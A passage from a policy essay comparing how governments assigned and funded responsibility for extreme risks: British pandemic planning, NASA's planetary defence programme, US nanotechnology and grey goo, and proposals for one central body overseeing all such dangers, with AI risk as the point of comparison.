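Officials had considered other diseases but expected them to do little harm. The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning compared two estimates from the 2017 public risk register. Flu might kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, while an emerging disease such as a new coronavirus might make several thousand ill and kill up to 100. The lower estimate fitted British experience. SARS, a coronavirus that spread from China in 2002, had caused four cases in Britain and no deaths, and MERS, another coronavirus, had caused five cases and three deaths. But in 2015 a single traveller had brought MERS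 to South Korea and started a major outbreak in its hospitals.

In 2016 health service officials even rehearsed for something similar in Exercise Alice, which simulated a large MERS outbreak in Britain. It left them with questions about quarantine, protective equipment and community testing, all of which mattered four years later. Exercise Cygnus, held the same year, showed that the plans for flu were inadequate for a severe pandemic. One participant told the Lords committee that Brexit had left little will to act on the results. Britain might therefore have struggled with a flu pandemic too, although probably less.

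Ownership gave Britain a strategy, exercises and many specialist teams, but it did not correct a mistaken belief about which disease would come. Hallett also found that planners had concentrated on coping with a pandemic and hardly considered stopping its spread, so they had not prepared to test and trace people on a large scale. Policymakers may not have taken even flu as seriously as its ranking suggests. Piers Millett, a biosecurity expert, told the Lords that senior policymakers reacted with "incredulity" to the idea that a disease could still kill millions.

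### NASA's duty to find asteroids

American politicians became interested in asteroids after a series of alarming events in space. Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, lists an asteroid's close approach to the Earth in 1989, a comet's collision with Jupiter in 1994 and another close approach in 2004 in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew by More Than 4000%* (2023). After the Jupiter collision, a House committee asked NASA to catalogue every asteroid and comet wider than a kilometre that crossed the Earth's orbit. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of such objects wider than 140 metres by 2020. It also made warning of impacts, and reducing the danger from them, one of NASA's legal purposes.

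NASA was then clearly the owner, and nobody in government seriously disputed that asteroids hit the Earth. An object wider than 140 metres strikes about once in 5,000 years, and one wider than a kilometre about once in a million years (NASA Office of Inspector General, *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards*, 2014). Yet Congress provided no money for the new task. For the next five years NASA spent less than $4 million a year on the search, less than its headquarters staff spent on travel (Dreier, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, 2019). During those years, the asteroid programme was in much the same position as Britain's 2021 promise on long-term AI risk.

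The table gives Dreier's figures for what happened next.

| Budget year | Spending on planetary defence | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7 million | Nothing since the 2005 law |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | The White House planned to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | NASA planned to tow a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon |
| 2016 | $50 million | NASA opened a Planetary Defense Coordination Office |
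| 2019 | $157 million | NASA was building a spacecraft to test deflection |

A National Research Council report in early 2010 strengthened the case for spending more, but Dreier points out that the main arguments had not changed since 2005. He thinks the money came because President Obama had cancelled a return to the Moon in favour of visiting an asteroid, so NASA needed to find suitable ones. The White House had already settled its request to double the budget when a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013, injuring more than 1,000 people. The Planetary Society's *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years* summarises the pattern as "External events drive policy" and "Internal events drive funding". Dreier infers the motive from the timing and from the wording of NASA's budget requests, which is good evidence but not proof. If he is right, asteroid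 hunters got their money as Kingdon would have expected, by attaching their proposal to a political opening that had little to do with the danger.

Attention and money therefore came before the dedicated office, which NASA created in January 2016 inside its planetary science division. According to JPL's *NASA Office to Coordinate Asteroid Detection, Hazard Mitigation* (2016), the office would supervise all NASA-funded work to find and study nearby asteroids and comets, issue warnings, and help coordinate the government's response to a threat, while the federal emergency agency would prepare for the effects of an impact on the ground. An advisory group had proposed such an office in 2010, and the inspector general had complained in a 2014 audit that one executive was running a loose collection of projects. The B612 Foundation, which campaigns for protection against asteroids, credited the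 audit in its *Our response to the NASA Planetary Defense Office* (2016) and said it had been asking for many of the same things for 14 years.

Spending roughly tripled between 2016 and 2019, mostly because of the test spacecraft, which accounted for $98 million of the 2019 total. Dreier suspects that Congress took an interest in the spacecraft partly because a Maryland laboratory had no other planetary mission coming up. In 2022 it hit a small asteroid and changed its orbit, the first time anyone had done this.

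The office has also made warnings routine. If an object wider than 10 metres has at least a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, NASA must notify the White House, Congress and other agencies. It did so in January 2025 for the asteroid 2024 YR4, and a month later new observations reduced the estimated risk to almost nothing. The American officials who were to watch for AI milestones in 2016 did not set out a procedure like this.

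*NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), by the agency's Office of Inspector General, estimates that NASA had found 45 per cent of objects wider than 140 metres by April 2025, up from 24 per cent in 2014 but still only half of what Congress had wanted by 2020. The auditors attribute much of the progress to bringing the work together in one office, but the larger budget must have helped too, and the two effects are hard to separate. As of May 2025, only one full-time civil servant oversaw the office, with help from a contractor.

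The National Science and Technology Council, which set superintelligence aside in its 2016 report, also issued a national strategy on asteroids that year. The same body under the same president treated two unlikely catastrophes very differently. This somewhat supports the belief explanation, because officials could calculate how often asteroids strike and knew what to do about them. But the council could also rely on NASA, which already had responsibility and a budget for asteroids, and no agency had an equivalent role for superintelligence.

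### Warnings about nanotechnology

The nanotechnology case is closer to AI because the feared disaster would have come from something the government was trying to develop. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny "assemblers" that would build almost anything out of individual molecules. He thought they could end scarcity, but warned that self-copying machines might escape control and consume the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". Risk Management Magazine's *Nanotech's Troubled Past* (2013) describes how his vision clashed with a more conventional one when Congress discussed the field's funding in 2003.

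By then the United States had a National Nanotechnology Initiative, which the Clinton administration had launched in 2000 to fund and coordinate research across federal agencies. The National Science and Technology Council oversaw it, as it later would AI. Its backers expected new industries and better medicine. They were also willing to look at ordinary risks, and agencies funded research on whether very small particles were toxic. In 2003 Congress passed a law that increased research funding and, as an article in The New Atlantis reported, provided for studies of ethical, legal, educational and workforce issues. The law also called for a single National Research Council study of responsible development, which was to cover self-replicating machines. No agency became responsible for preventing the disaster Drexler had described.

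Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist and the Initiative's best-known scientific advocate, dismissed assemblers on the grounds that a machine placing atoms one at a time would need "fingers" too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. In *Drexler Smalley Debate*, their published exchange of 2003, Drexler replied that his assemblers, like the enzymes in living cells, neither had nor needed such fingers. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of having "scared our children".

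Drexler's supporters thought Smalley had a financial motive. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, says Smalley feared for government funding after the computer scientist Bill Joy published a widely read article in April 2000 about the dangers of such technologies. A writer for Nanotechnology Now, also sympathetic to Drexler, says Smalley declared assemblers impossible to distance the field from fears that might threaten its funding.

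These accounts do not establish why officials set the warnings aside. They come from one side of a bitter argument, and they concern Smalley, a university professor, not a government official. Smalley could also have had both scientific and financial motives, since a chemist who sincerely thought assemblers were impossible would have been even more annoyed to see them endanger a research budget. The public case against Drexler was mainly scientific, and the financial motive is plausible but unproven.

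A later development suggests that more than science was involved. In 2006 the National Research Council called for basic exploratory experiments on Drexler's kind of manufacturing. Some years later, another article in The New Atlantis reported that no federal research money had gone to these experiments. However, the agencies may simply have had more promising projects to fund. The experiments would also have tested whether assemblers could work, not how to prevent an accident.

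Officials may also have been right about grey goo. Drexler, who had issued the warning, and his colleague Chris Phoenix later argued that machines that could not copy themselves would be a simpler way to manufacture things, so nobody would have a reason to build the dangerous kind. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler calls the scenario an "obsolete distraction" from other serious concerns about the technology. An initiative with a strong interest in growth did ignore his warning, but his later view weakens the case as evidence that growth-minded offices neglect real dangers.

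### One body for every extreme risk

If single departments prepare badly, a government could make one central body responsible for all such dangers. *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021) argues for this in New Zealand, for risks including AI, pandemics, nanotechnology and asteroids. It argues that departments are too busy with daily work and see too little outside their own fields. Each department also thinks its own risks are important, so somebody else has to compare them. Like Britain, New Zealand had mistakenly planned mainly for flu, and its decision-makers had not considered closing the border or managed quarantine, the measures that worked best against COVID-19.

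Boyd and Wilson compare eight arrangements, from a risk team in the prime minister's department to a Ministry for the Future. They prefer a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, supported by a committee of members of Parliament. The commissioner would have guaranteed funding and report publicly, and the work would continue through elections.

Boyd and Wilson partly concede the objection that a commissioner independent of the government cannot make departments do anything. They note that New Zealand's governments sometimes seem to ignore the existing commissioner for the environment, and that a hostile government can deprive an internal agency of influence or abolish an external one.

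A body at the centre of government can still have too little power. Britain's emergency planners did, even though they were in the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister. Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told the Lords committee that early in the pandemic no unit there was strong enough to coordinate departments' work and put decisions to ministers.

Hallett nevertheless wants the Cabinet Office to lead on emergencies that affect the whole country, because it can use the prime minister's authority. The health department, for example, would have to persuade the Home Office to provide new facilities at the border and the Treasury to support people who lost work. Michael Gove, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the inquiry that "too much was asked" of the health department early on, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform'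 to civil emergency planning*. Hallett also proposes an independent body to give advice, so that neither institution has to be both powerful and detached from politics.

Her plan still depends on ministers staying interested, and before the pandemic the government had abolished the ministerial committee that oversaw such threats. The staff of a central body would also need the right beliefs about the risks, since planners in the Cabinet Office had also assumed that a pandemic meant flu. Boyd and Wilson want somebody chosen for their understanding of extreme risks, which would change the beliefs of the people responsible as well as where they worked.

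### Necessary, sufficient or neither

Pandemics have two rows in this comparison because officials treated flu differently from other diseases. Asteroids also have two because NASA's funding changed so much after 2010.

| Danger | Owner | What officials believed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu pandemic, Britain before 2020 | Health department | Very serious and fairly likely | Wrote a strategy and held exercises, but left many lessons unapplied |
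| New coronavirus, Britain before 2020 | Health department | Likely to stay small | Held one exercise and did little to prepare for a large outbreak |
| Asteroids, United States, 2005–2009 | NASA | Real but rare | Ran a small search |
| Asteroids, United States, 2010–2022 | NASA, with a special office from 2016 | Real but rare | Expanded the search and tested deflection |
| Self-replicating machines, United States, 2000–2004 | Nobody | Impossible, according to the field's leading spokesman | Commissioned studies |

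Having an owner was not enough to make the government act on a risk. NASA had a legal duty for five years without the money to fulfil it, and the health department was responsible for every kind of pandemic but prepared mainly for one. Policymakers can evidently believe that a danger is real without believing that it deserves money this year. Between 2005 and 2009, asteroids had both an owner and some conviction, in terms of the earlier two-by-two table, and the government still did little about them.

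It is harder to say whether ownership was necessary. None of the governments took substantial action on a danger that had no owner, but this is nearly true by definition, because a government that spends money on a danger has to give the money to somebody. The nanotechnology case doesn't settle the question, because that danger had neither an owner nor officials known to believe in it. A dedicated office, at least, was not necessary, because NASA's asteroid budget grew more than tenfold before the agency had one.

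Three cases from two countries are too few to support a general rule, and they differ in important ways. Astronomers can count asteroids and predict their orbits, and no industry loses money when NASA looks for them. Pandemics have killed people throughout history. Only the nanotechnology case involved a hypothetical danger from a technology the government wanted to develop, and the feared disaster has not happened.
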